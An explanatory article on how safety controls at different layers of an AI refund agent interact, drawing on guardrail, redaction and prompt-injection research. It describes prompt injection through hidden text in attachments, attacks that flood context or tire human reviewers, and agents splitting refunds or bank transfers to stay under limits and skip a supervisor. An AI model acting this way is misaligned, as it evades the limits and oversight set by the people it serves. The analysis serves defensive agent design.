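# How controls at one layer of an AI agent stack create failures at others

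## What are the layers of an AI agent, and how can a control at one cause a failure at another?

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next) running inside other software that lets it act. The software gives the model a task, carries out the actions it outputs, returns the results and prompts it for the next one. Companies use agents to write code, do research and answer customers. Because an agent can spend money, delete files or send messages, its developers add controls. A control is anything that helps prevent, limit or detect harm, including model training, filters, permissions, approvals and logs.

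Different teams usually look after the controls in different parts of the system, and a control in one part can change what happens in another. For instance, a filter that hides customers' card numbers to protect their privacy can also disable a fraud check that compares those numbers. Failures like this are easy to miss because the filter passes every test its own team would think to run.

### One task through the loop

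Suppose an online kitchenware shop runs an agent to handle complaints. The agent can read tickets, look up accounts and orders, issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, and email customers. A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked and asks for her money back.

The framework, which is the software that runs the agent's loop, first puts together a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. The model then produces either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the framework to do something. Here it produces a call to look up the order. The framework runs the lookup, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. The prompt now shows a $64 kettle delivered two days ago, and the model produces a call to issue a refund. The payment system confirms the refund, the framework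 adds the confirmation to the prompt, and the model produces a call to send an email. On the next pass, the model writes a closing message with no tool call, and the turn ends.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, including two details that are important for controls. First, Codex sends the full history with every request, so that no request depends on the server having stored an earlier one. In practice, the model has only the information about the task that the current prompt contains. Second, the history grows with every tool call, while the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once, has a fixed size. Once the history passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step engineers call compaction.

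When a control rejects an action, the rejection usually also ends up in the agent's prompt. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent that files travel expenses. The company's system flags a hotel bill above the nightly cap, and the agent may then stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. In that case, the cap has both held back the claim and given the agent new information that changed its plan. Any control that stops a step without ending the run will have some effect like this on later steps.

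### The layers, and one control at each

A layer is a part of the agent system with its own function and usually its own owner. Published lists divide the system differently (Anthropic counts four layers), and the same term can mean different things. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the software through which a model receives context, proposes actions, uses tools and keeps state, which is roughly the framework. Anthropic uses it for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under. A finer division is more useful for studying controls because it separates parts that different people change at different times. The shop's agent has eight layers, with one control at each.

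| Layer | What it does | Control in the refund agent | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next step and writes the text | Training to decline openly fraudulent requests | Model vendor |
| Context and memory | Holds the current ticket and notes from earlier ones | Notes on a customer expire after 30 days | Agent team |
| Data access | Determines which records reach the agent | Redaction masks card numbers | Privacy team |
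| Tools and permissions | Carry out actions in other systems | The refund tool rejects any payment above $100 that lacks approval | Payments team |
| Guardrails | Inspect inputs, outputs and tool calls during the run | A check stops a refund if the card has already received three that month | Fraud team |
| Framework | Runs the loop, connects the tools, times the checks | The run ends after 20 tool calls | Platform team |
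| Human approval | Lets a person allow or reject an action | A supervisor decides on refunds above $100 | Support team |
| Logging and governance | Records events and sets the rules | Auditors review all refunds above $100 each month | Audit team |

This set-up is ordinary. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval as a suitable job for an agent, proposes rating each tool by factors such as reversibility and financial impact, and recommends sending actions such as large refunds to a person. It also advises builders to layer their guardrails, because one alone is unlikely to protect enough and several specialised ones make the agent more resilient. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) treats guardrails as one layer of a broader governance system and places other controls in the architecture, the choice of model or the design of human work.

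Advice like this leads to agents with many controls. The reasoning is strong when an attacker has to get past all of them, but weaker when one control removes something another needs. Telling which case applies requires examining the controls together.

### Four ways to lose the same money

Suppose the shop pays a refund that it should have refused. There are at least four quite different explanations.

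The fraud team's check may have a bug that resets its monthly count of refunds per card every Monday, so a sixth refund goes through. The failure is in the control itself, and the remedy is to repair the check.

Someone may also have attacked the agent where the shop had no defence. Suppose a customer attaches a PDF receipt containing hidden instructions to approve the claim. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make the agent follow instructions placed in a message, document or tool result. The shop had no control for inspecting attachments. Such gaps often occur where one owner's responsibility ends. For example, the sandbox in Codex restricts file and network access only for the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and Bolin points out that tools from elsewhere have to enforce their own guardrails.

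An ordinary fault can do the same damage without an attacker. If the courier's data feed breaks and the order system lists every parcel as undelivered, the model may classify forty customers as due a refund and email them an apology. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, call this a cascading failure, in which a malfunction in one component causes unexpected changes in others, whether in the same layer or in layers above or below. They think upward cascades are more likely because higher layers depend on lower ones, but a poor choice by the agent can also worsen a weakness in a lower layer. They conclude that nobody can secure reliability one layer at a time. They base this on how the components depend on one another and do not count actual failures.

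In the remaining case, every component works as intended. The privacy team masks card numbers before account records reach the agent. The fraud check uses the card number in those records to look for earlier refunds. Its code has not changed, but it now receives a blank, finds no earlier refunds and lets the payment pass. One person with five accounts and a single card can collect a refund on each account.

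This last kind of failure can be defined fairly exactly. A control causes a failure at another layer when:

1. the control does what its specification asks;
2. the other layer relied on a condition that the control changed;
3. the harm would not have happened without that change.

The third condition is hard to check in practice. A log of the bad refund will show that the fraud check missed a repeat claim, just as it would if the check were broken. To find out whether the redaction caused the miss, someone has to run the same ticket again with the redaction switched off.

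It is hard to say how common such failures are. Lu and Bengio (2026) write in *AI Safety* that incidents show safety failures often arise across multiple layers. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) argue in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that securing components one by one does not work, because combining them creates weaknesses that none had alone. Both statements fit the redaction example, but they fit the hidden text in the PDF and the broken courier feed equally well. They are therefore evidence that layers interact, but only weak evidence that working controls often cause the failures.

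### Safety engineering before AI

Engineers in other fields have long known about this. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) note in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that components can cause accidents by interacting in unsafe ways, even when none of them has failed.

Cockpit doors are an example from aviation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required reinforced doors to keep intruders out. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited until the captain had left the cockpit, kept the door locked and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of BEA, the French air-accident investigator, found that the door rules had assumed a threat from outside the cockpit, and noted that "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from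 both sides." The door resisted entry as designed, so nobody could get in to stop the descent.

BEA nevertheless recommended no change to the design of the doors, because it considered an attack in flight the greater danger. It was also cautious about a rule that European regulators had proposed soon after the crash, which would require two people in the cockpit at all times, because letting an extra person in might create new security risks. A control can be worth keeping even if it contributes to a disaster, and this also applies to redaction in the shop.

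Some systems are more prone to such accidents than others, and the sociologist Charles Perrow tried to explain why after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Dulac and colleagues summarise his answer in two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity is the potential for components to affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters the state of others. An agent seems to have a good deal of both. Each tool result becomes part of the text the model uses to choose what to do next, often within seconds and with no person in between, and the model's response to an unfamiliar prompt is hard to predict.

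Perrow concluded that accidents in such systems are inevitable. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. They rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and would rather remove hazards, simplify the design and make the parts less dependent on each other. For the shop, this might mean a refund tool that can pay only the card used for the order, and never more than the order cost. Such a tool would make some of the later checks unnecessary. It is an open question whether their ranking carries over from reactors and spacecraft to language models, but the ranking is a reason to question the habit of answering every incident with another guardrail.

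### Five routes from one layer to another

A control can disrupt another layer by removing information that the other layer needs. The masked card number is one example, and the deletion of old notes is another. A supervisor records that a customer must send back a faulty mixer before receiving any more money. On day 31 the retention rule deletes the note, and the model treats the customer's next claim like anyone else's. Wibowo and Polyzos describe how attackers can cause a similar loss on purpose by keeping up a long, harmless conversation until the safety instructions at the start of it no longer fit in the context window.

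A control can also cause a failure at another layer when it blocks one action but leaves others available. For example, a customer claims $180. The refund tool rejects the payment because it exceeds the $100 limit, and the rejection is added to the prompt. The model might then ask the supervisor, as the payments team intended, or it might issue two refunds of $90. Each refund is within the limit, and the fraud check allows up to three per card. If both go through, the limit has led the model to bypass the supervisor, who should have judged the claim.

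A control can cause a failure through bad timing even when its decision is correct. Suppose the shop screens incoming tickets for fraud while the agent is already working on them. OpenAI describes running guardrails alongside the agent as the default in its own agent software, where a violation raises an exception. If the exception comes just after the refund, the run stops with the money paid, no email sent and no entry on the ticket. The customer hears nothing and writes again, and a new run begins from a ticket that has no record of the payment. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* also describes a blocking mode, in which the check must finish before the agent starts, but this makes the reply slower.

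Other controls move work to someone else. After complaints that its check blocks harmless refunds (false positives), the fraud team changes the check to send doubtful cases to the supervisor. The requests she reviews rise from ten a day to two hundred, and she begins to approve them unread, including the refunds above $100 that she used to study carefully. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Wibowo and Polyzos add that an attacker can exploit a tired reviewer by hiding a harmful action among many harmless ones.

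Finally, a control can change what the organisation measures. The shop's auditors look at refunds above $100. When the payments team introduces the limit and the agent starts splitting large claims, refunds of that size nearly vanish from the monthly review. The auditors may reasonably conclude that the limit has cut losses and agree to raise it, although the shop is paying out as much as before in smaller amounts. Xing and Lin propose monitoring that spans several layers, because related anomalies can stay hidden when each layer has its own monitor. In the shop, that would mean adding up refunds by customer and by order, and comparing the totals with the tool's record of rejected payments.

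## What does an agent do after a guardrail blocks its action?

A guardrail on tool calls is a check between the model and its tools. When the model outputs a call, the guardrail receives the tool's name, the arguments and some context, such as the conversation so far or the customer's record. The guardrail may be a few lines of code, a set of formal rules or a second language model. It allows the call, blocks it, sends it back with corrective feedback or refers it to a person. If the run continues, the guardrail's response enters the prompt, as it did with the rejected hotel bill, and its wording affects what the agent does next.

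Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle wants her $64 refund on a gift card because she is about to close the credit card she paid with. The shop requires refunds to go to the original payment method. The model outputs a call to put the refund on a gift card, and the guardrail blocks it.

| Response | What the agent's prompt now contains | What the agent may do next |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | A notice that the call did not run | Repeat the call, try another amount, or tell the customer she cannot have a refund |
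| Corrective feedback | The rule on payment methods and a hint to use the original card | Change the payment method and call again, or ask the customer if the card still works |
| Question to a supervisor | The supervisor's decision, once she has made it | Pay as she directs, or pass on her refusal |
| Fixed refusal | A standard apology in place of the agent's own message | Wait for the customer to write again |

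If the guardrail blocks an action without giving a reason, the model has to guess whether the problem is the amount, the gift card or the customer. It may also use a different tool, for example by emailing the customer that her refund is on its way.

### Denials with and without a reason

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how much difference a reason makes. Their guardrail, LeanGuard, checks every call against a policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the guardrail decides as follows:

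Allow ⇔ (at least one permit covers the call) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no rule hits an error).

The last condition makes LeanGuard fail-closed, so it blocks a call when the check itself fails, for instance because a record is missing. Rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent looked up an order before changing it. LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of events, so it does not accept a note in a tool result as evidence that the customer has agreed. Sankar and colleagues prove that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of the policy. The proof does not cover mistakes in the policy, errors in the database or harmful text that the agent writes to a customer.

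Five Qwen models of different sizes attempted 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in retail, air travel and telecoms. Each model attempted each task once without the guardrail, once with the guardrail only denying actions, and once with it also stating the broken rule and giving a hint. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model size (parameters) | No guardrail | Denial with feedback | Bare denial |
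|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 48.9 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
| 2 billion | 68.3 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| 4 billion | 83.8 | 82.4 | 79.5 |
| 9 billion | 84.9 | 83.1 | 80.9 |
| 27 billion | 77.7 | 71.2 | 75.9 |
| All models | 72.7 | 70.9 | 68.9 |

Bare denials lowered scores by 3.8 points overall, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Denials with feedback lowered scores by 1.8 points. That drop could easily be due to chance, as could the two-point gap between feedback and bare denials. With feedback, results ranged from a gain of 4.4 points for the 2-billion model to a loss of 6.5 for the largest. The feedback probably doesn't explain most of the largest model's poor result. That model solved 43 tasks only with bare denials, and in 35 of those the agent with feedback never received a denial.

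With feedback, success fell by 7.9 points in retail, the domain closest to the shop, and rose slightly in the other two domains. Part of the drop in retail may come from a rule that allowed only one modification per order, which is stricter than the benchmark's own policy.

The agents' next steps give clearer evidence that feedback helps than the task scores do. After a bare denial, the agent's next attempt repeated the same call 30% of the time, and the guardrail denied it again. With feedback, this fell to 22%. Sankar and colleagues also counted recoveries, in which the agent met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Recoveries rose from 34 of 620 denied actions without feedback to 48 of 526 with it.

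Even with feedback, more than nine in ten denied actions never went through. Of the policy's 1,613 denials, 344 were for actions that the agent had already completed or that the policy ruled out entirely, so the right response was to stop. Others needed an earlier step, the customer's approval or a different tool. The smallest model recovered five actions with feedback and five without, which suggests that a correct hint does little to help a model that cannot act on it.

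LeanGuard's developers also tried having the software correct the denied call. For 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, it searched for a nearby call that the policy would allow and found one in 88 cases. In 64 of those, the correction was to send a refund to the original payment method, as the kettle refund requires. The search ran after the experiment, so no agent used these corrections. A permitted call may also not be what the customer wants. In the kettle case, she asked for a gift card because she was closing the credit card, so somebody still has to ask her what to do.

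On this evidence, an explained denial is the better default when the agent can fix the problem. However, the explanation carries a risk, because a denial can itself disclose protected information.

### Retrying and revising

In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a framework that gives an agent feedback and a limited number of retries. Before each step, three guardrails check whether the proposed calls have valid arguments, whether the agent has skipped a tool it needs, and whether any call is redundant or irrelevant. If any guardrail finds a problem, the framework combines the feedback into one message and the agent revises its plan. After two unsuccessful retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

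The check for skipped tools is unusual because it prompts the agent to do more. A guardrail that can only block would not help with missing calls, which made up almost half the failures of Claude Opus 4.5 and more than half for some of the other five models in the study.

Without guardrails, Opus 4.5 failed 151 of the benchmark's 580 scenarios on one framework and passed 429. With them, it passed 30 of the 151 and failed 2 of the 429, a useful net gain of just under five percentage points. There are reasons to expect a smaller gain elsewhere. Most of the authors work for Vectara, which sells an agent platform, and one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the results. The authors also removed scenarios with several equally valid solutions, where a guardrail seems especially likely to object to a reasonable choice.

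Revision matters most when a single task mixes a legitimate request with an attack. Suppose the kettle customer's receipt contains hidden text telling the agent to refund a second order as well. Blocking the whole plan stops both refunds, including the one the customer is owed. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that when existing guardrails detected a prompt injection, the agent completed the user's original task in fewer than 3% of cases.

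Their alternative is a guardrail model that returns "proceed", "update" or "refuse". An "update" adds a written analysis to the agent's context. The agent can then revise its plan up to three times, and the guardrail checks each revision. Across four agent models and two kinds of injection, the average rate of successful attacks fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the agents completed 68.60% of the users' tasks instead of 28.45%.

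A comparison on one of those agents, Qwen3-32B, shows why both numbers are necessary. Sun and colleagues put an existing guardrail, TS-Guard, into the same loop and planted instructions in tool results. Only 4% of attacks succeeded, but the agent refused almost everything and completed fewer than 1% of the users' tasks. With the new guardrail, 6% of attacks succeeded, which is worse than TS-Guard on that measure alone, but the agent completed 62% of the tasks.

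Revision carries some risk. Before Sun and colleagues trained their model to give this kind of feedback, it let through about half as many attacks on average as it did afterward, mostly because it refused more. An agent that revises its plan instead of refusing keeps working with the attacker's text in its context.

### When the blocked action was legitimate

Feedback can do little if the guardrail should have allowed the call. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied a guardrail that blocks actions that would be hard to undo. It uses a hand-written list of which tools reverse which others to look for a way to undo each proposed change, then scores that method from 0 to 1. If the score is below 0.80, the guardrail replaces the agent's message with a fixed refusal.

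Across six models and the three domains of τ²-bench, average scores improved in only 8 of 18 combinations. Weaker models handling airline bookings gained the most. In retail, five of the six models did worse, and gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The guardrail most often blocked retail calls for returns, exchanges and cancellations, which it treats as irreversible because they have effects outside the system. Customers often have good reason to ask for these, and Kang and colleagues think this plausibly explains the losses. They did not label the blocked calls as harmful or harmless, so a false-positive rate cannot be calculated from their data.

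It is also unclear whether the analysis of reversibility produced the airline gains. A stripped-down version that refused nearly every change raised one model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Either way, the rule would be a poor fit for the shop, because the agent's main job is issuing refunds, which are hard to reverse.

Wrongly blocking an action early in a task can also make later steps fail. In a separate test of LeanGuard on simulated medical tasks, the guardrail blocked agents from registering new patients, and most later calls failed because the patient did not exist in the system. The agents completed 45.9% of the harmless medical tasks without the guardrail and 0.3% with it. Sankar and colleagues had deliberately given the agents no permission to write data in this test, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-configured guardrail would perform.

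Other guardrails look for prompt injection by estimating which text led the model to propose an action. If outside text had more influence than the user's request, they treat this as a sign of attack. In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) point out that legitimate tasks often show the same pattern. For example, a user may ask an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent has to look the number up with a tool, so the payment depends on the tool's output even though the user chose the recipient.

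They built 24 matched cases in which the same authorised action used a value either from the user or from a legitimate tool. Taking the value from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than switching to an unauthorised action. A cut-off that let every authorised action through caught only 25% of the unauthorised ones with one scoring model and 38% with the other. The shop's agent gets its order details from a lookup, so its legitimate refunds could look suspicious for the same reason.

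Ahad and colleagues then studied what happened after a block. They ran an agent on 14 tasks, 420 times in all, with and without a guardrail called AttriGuard. At the end of each run, they checked whether the effect the user had authorised had occurred. In the kettle example, they would check that $64 reached the right customer by a permitted route.

In the runs where outside text contradicted the user, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised actions, and the user never got the authorised result in any of those cases. One likely reason is that the agent can still take the authorised action after an unauthorised one is blocked, but has no good alternative when the authorised action itself is blocked. The numbers are too small to give reliable rates.

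The guardrail still did more good than harm in these runs. The unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without it and 2 of 70 with it. The authorised effect occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though chance could explain that increase. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that users would get fewer authorised results with the guardrail when outside text contradicted them.

The benchmark's own measure of success gave a different result from the check on the authorised effect in 18 of the 420 runs. In 13 of those 18, the benchmark passed the task although the user had not got the authorised effect. A shop that tests only whether the agent closes a ticket could make the same mistake.

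In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a block could also let the next group of tool calls run without the usual inspection. This affected 18 of the 168 sensitive calls in the guarded runs, and two of the 18 led to the unauthorised outcome. The cause was a fault in the code, which a test that ended with the first block would not have found. A small patch removed it.

### False alarms over a long task

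A guardrail usually checks every call, so even a small error rate can affect many long tasks. If it flags each harmless call independently with probability *f*, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless calls is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

The kettle refund takes three calls. At a false-positive rate of 2% per call, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 6%. For a 40-call task, it is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance for 40 calls is about 4%. A team that tests its guardrail on short tickets may therefore see few problems until the agent starts doing longer work.

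Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A guardrail that wrongly blocks one gift-card refund will probably block others. At the same average false-alarm rate, clustering means that fewer tasks trigger a false alarm, but those that do may trigger several. Retrying does not help if the guardrail applies fixed rules, because the same call in the same circumstances gets the same result. A guardrail based on a language model may give a different result on a second attempt, which can let a harmless call through but also gives a harmful one another chance.

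Naik and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.5% per task, not per call. It is the share of previously successful scenarios that failed once the guardrails were on, so it leaves out false alarms from which the agent recovered. Their scenarios are also short, averaging about two steps that must happen in sequence. If losses grew in line with length, the guardrails would cause roughly 9% of 40-step tasks to fail. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two lost scenarios.

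### Attempts that caused no loss

An effective block also hides how often the agent tries to break a rule. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) studied this in a simulated bank. The bank limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned customers from splitting larger sums to get around the limit. One version blocked forbidden transfers and counted the attempts, while another let them through and counted the completed violations.

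On tasks that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed a violation in 41% of cases in the permissive version. A bank that blocked the transfers and counted only completed violations would have recorded none, and might have concluded that the model respected the limit. The two percentages come from separate runs, so their difference does not measure how many violations the block prevented.

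Asking the model what it would do would not have revealed the problem either. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules when it had no tools, but with tools it broke them in 63% of even the plainest requests. The other model in the study, Mistral 7B, kept to the rules on plain requests but broke them in 76% of ambiguous ones. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave quite differently.

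Yu and colleagues also describe a case in which the model split a $2,000 transfer into two of $1,000, much as the shop's agent might split a $180 refund. This happened in the permissive version, where no block had come first, but the model already had the limit in its instructions. The case shows that a model may split payments without being blocked first, not that blocking makes splitting more likely.

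Counting attempts can also exaggerate the danger. Sankar and colleagues found several hundred calls in their unguarded runs that LeanGuard's policy would have denied. At least 33 of these had run and changed data. Most of the others used a tool or argument that the agent's interface did not accept, or came before a required step such as identifying the customer.

A count of attempts also leaves out what the agent did next. To find out, the shop would still have to match blocked refunds with later payments, which it would also have to do to catch split claims.

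## How do redaction, access filters and logging change what an agent does?

Data controls take effect earlier than guardrails, which check an action after the model has proposed it. Data controls determine what text the model has when it chooses an action and which values its tools receive. Their owners usually test them by measuring how much personal data gets through, but the agent still has to do its job with the data that remains.

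### Redaction and mixed-up customers

Redaction software looks for personal data in a text and replaces it before the text reaches the model. It can find email addresses and card numbers by their format. Names have no fixed format, so many products add a small model trained to recognise them.

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 100 invented résumés. Format rules and a search for the applicant's name, which the system already had, caught 88.9% of the personal data but missed every referee's name. Adding a name recogniser raised this to 100% and took as little as 13 milliseconds, compared with nine seconds for a typical model call. However, the résumés shared one layout and used only a few names. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) tested one of the same tools, Microsoft's Presidio, on 300 more varied documents, and it left 52%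 of the identifiers readable. The paper's own best detector left 7% readable but also removed a fifth of the non-sensitive text.

Replacing every name with the same word can also make an agent confuse people. Suppose Eva Berg buys a kettle for her sister Anna, and both have accounts with the shop. The kettle arrives cracked, and Eva asks the shop to refund her, not Anna. If the software replaces every name with REDACTED, the model reads that REDACTED bought a kettle for REDACTED and wants the money paid to REDACTED. The account lookup returns two customers called REDACTED, and the agent may pay either one.

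The usual fix is a consistent placeholder, so that Eva is always PERSON_1 and Anna is always PERSON_2. This preserves the fact that the ticket involves two people, which the agent needs. It can still fail because the software matches strings and doesn't recognize different forms of a name as the same person. In the scheme that Yashwant and colleagues used, a full name and a first name alone get different numbers. If the ticket gives Eva's full name and she signs her message "Eva", she gets two placeholders, and the ticket appears to the model to involve three people.

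Nobody seems to have measured how often redaction causes this mix-up, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to it in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. They took 87 retail tasks from τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, and added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the simulated customer asking for help. The customer asking for help could give a street address if asked. Thirteen models attempted the tasks with four versions of the account lookup. The table shows percentages of conversations, averaged over both orders of the two customers in the database.

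| What the lookup returns | Agent changed the wrong account | Agent disclosed the other customer's data | Agent named the other customer's street | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Both customers in full | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Both customers, street partly masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| No account until the customer gives a matching street | 0 | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

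The agents completed 66.0% of the tasks when only one customer in the database matched. When a second customer also matched and the lookup returned only the first match, which was the wrong customer, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

The partly masked lookup is the closest of the four to redaction. It nearly eliminated changes to the wrong account, but the agents asked customers to pick their address from a list, which revealed a stranger's street name. The street check avoided this because the software compared the addresses itself, without showing the model the other record. But it lets in anyone who knows the customer's street, so the shop would still need to verify who is writing.

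Redaction software can also remove words that are not personal. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency whose software mistook two common Romanian words for usernames. It masked them for eleven days before anyone noticed, degrading about 3,000 passages. Masking real identifiers had improved the assistant's answers, because the model stopped copying details of old cases into new ones.

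### Placeholders that reach the payment tool

Suppose the model sees Eva's card number as CARD_1 and outputs a call to refund $64 to CARD_1. If no software converts the placeholder back to the real number, the payment system rejects the call, and the agent may tell Eva that her card has a problem. A tool that accepts any text can do more damage. It might issue a gift card in the name of PERSON_1 and report success.

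*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents depend on getting the real values back. In one test, a remote model wrote programs to query hospital records, and a local computer ran them. Without protection, 78.5% of trials sent a protected value to the remote model. One-way masking cut this to 0.34% or less, but only 59% of programs ran successfully with one model and 45% with the other, compared with 98% and 95% without masking. When local software restored the values just before running the program, 92% and 88% ran successfully, and no more than 1% of trials leaked a protected value. A separate comparison with one of the models kept the placeholders and varied only whether the values were restored; the agent answered 84% of the questions correctly with restoration and 5% without it.

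Restoration alone does not keep the values from the model, because a tool's reply may contain them. In a shopping test by Li and colleagues, one-way masking leaked values in up to 23% of trials because it did not mask the search results returned to the model. The shop's software would therefore have to mask the payment confirmation as well as the ticket.

The form of the placeholder also affects the result. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) tested four models on 200 invented tasks involving files, commands and passwords. The models succeeded on 93.5% to 100% of the tasks with the original text and on 2.5% with generic labels. Placeholders that named the type of data, and that software could convert back to the original, raised success only to between 20.5% and 38.5%. The paper's own system reached 89.5% to 100%. It keeps the useful parts of a file path, such as the folder and the file extension,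 and replaces a password with a fake one in the same format. These tasks depended heavily on file paths, so generic labels would probably do less harm to a refund agent.

Realistic substitutes can also mislead the model. Ma and colleagues gave agents 200 tasks containing private information and rated the results for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 2.42 with the original text, 2.21 with numbered placeholders and 1.69 with invented names and details. A fake value may work well when the model only has to pass it on, as with a password, and badly when the model has to reason about it.

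Ma and colleagues also varied when their software restored protected values. When it restored them while the agent was still planning, 51% were readable in the text the agent received. Waiting until the authorised tool call cut this to 1.6% without reducing helpfulness. This supports restoring values only at the tool boundary, although the work has not yet been peer reviewed.

Reversible placeholders need a table that links each one to its real value, and this table becomes a new target for attackers. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, an attacker with one session's credentials recovered every value in that session, and an attacker with the master secret recovered every value in all sessions. Keeping the table only in working memory, as *LLM-Redactor* (2026) does, avoids leaving a copy on disk, but a crash destroys the table. If the shop's server restarts while a refund is waiting for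 the supervisor, her approval releases a payment to CARD_1, and no software can convert that placeholder back to the real card number.

The restoring software also needs rules for which tools may receive which values. Otherwise, hidden text in a receipt could get the agent to email CARD_1 to a stranger, and the email tool would fill in the real card number. Limiting restoration does not stop the attack itself. Ma and colleagues found that injected instructions succeeded in 74% of 74 test cases without protection and in 64% when the software restored values only for recipients the user had named. That difference could be due to chance.

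Consistent placeholders may not fix the shop's fraud check either, which looks for one card used across several accounts. Xia and Park's software uses a new secret key in each session so that nobody can link the same value across sessions by its placeholder. This protects privacy, but the fraud check needs that link. The shop could give each card a permanent token, but then anyone with the tickets could follow a customer over time. It would be safer to run the check on the real numbers in the payment system and return only the count of earlier refunds to the agent.

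### Documents the agent is not allowed to see

Many agents search a company's documents before they answer, and an access filter removes the documents that the user or agent may not read. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three ways to build one. The search can check access labels stored with each passage, but changing the policy then requires rewriting many labels. The company can keep restricted documents in a separate store, which duplicates data. Or the search can return everything it finds and let other software remove the forbidden passages. This third method is the easiest to build but the weakest, because a single fault exposes forbidden passages to the model.

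Redaction, access filters and logging can each give the agent a shorter list of results with no sign that anything is missing. Suppose the shop's safety team learns that one batch of kettles can give electric shocks once cracked, and writes a notice telling staff to collect every cracked kettle. The notice also discusses a dispute with the supplier, so the team restricts it to safety and legal staff. The refund agent searches with the support team's access rights and finds only the general returns policy. It pays the $64, tells the customer to keep the kettle and, if she asks about a recall, says there isn't one.

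Zhao and colleagues prove a limit that applies to this case. Suppose everything the agent can read is the same whether no notice exists or the filter has hidden one. Then, for any model and any prompt:

P(agent acts before asking | no notice exists) = P(agent acts before asking | a notice exists but is hidden).

If the two situations look slightly different to the agent, its probability of asking a question can differ between them by at most the total-variation distance between what it sees in each, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of observations. A stricter prompt can make the agent ask more questions, but it will ask just as many when nothing is missing, so the search tool has to tell it whether something is missing.

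Nobody seems to have measured how often access filters lead agents to give unsupported answers like the one about the recall. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect document-search systems, found 26 studies of access control and similar measures, 96% of which reported a net improvement. Those studies judged whether restricted documents were retrieved, routed or available for answering, so they would count hiding the safety notice as a success.

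The obvious fix is to tell the agent when the filter has withheld something. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which users asked for an irreversible action, such as cancelling a reservation. Sometimes a second record matched the request equally well, so the right response was to ask which one the user meant. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents acted without asking.

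| Search result | 36 older models (average) | Three newest models (range) |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80 | 96–100 |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79 | 93–100 |
| One of two records, with a note that others may match | 79 | 3–14 |
| One of two records, with a count of two | 54 | 0 |
| Both records | 20 | 0 |

The older models mostly ignored the general note. The newest, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, followed it, but when it appeared they acted in fewer than 15% of runs even when only one record existed. A standing warning that "some documents may be restricted" could therefore make a current agent stop on nearly every ticket. A count that appears only when the filter has removed something looks more useful, if agents treat missing policies as they treat missing records.

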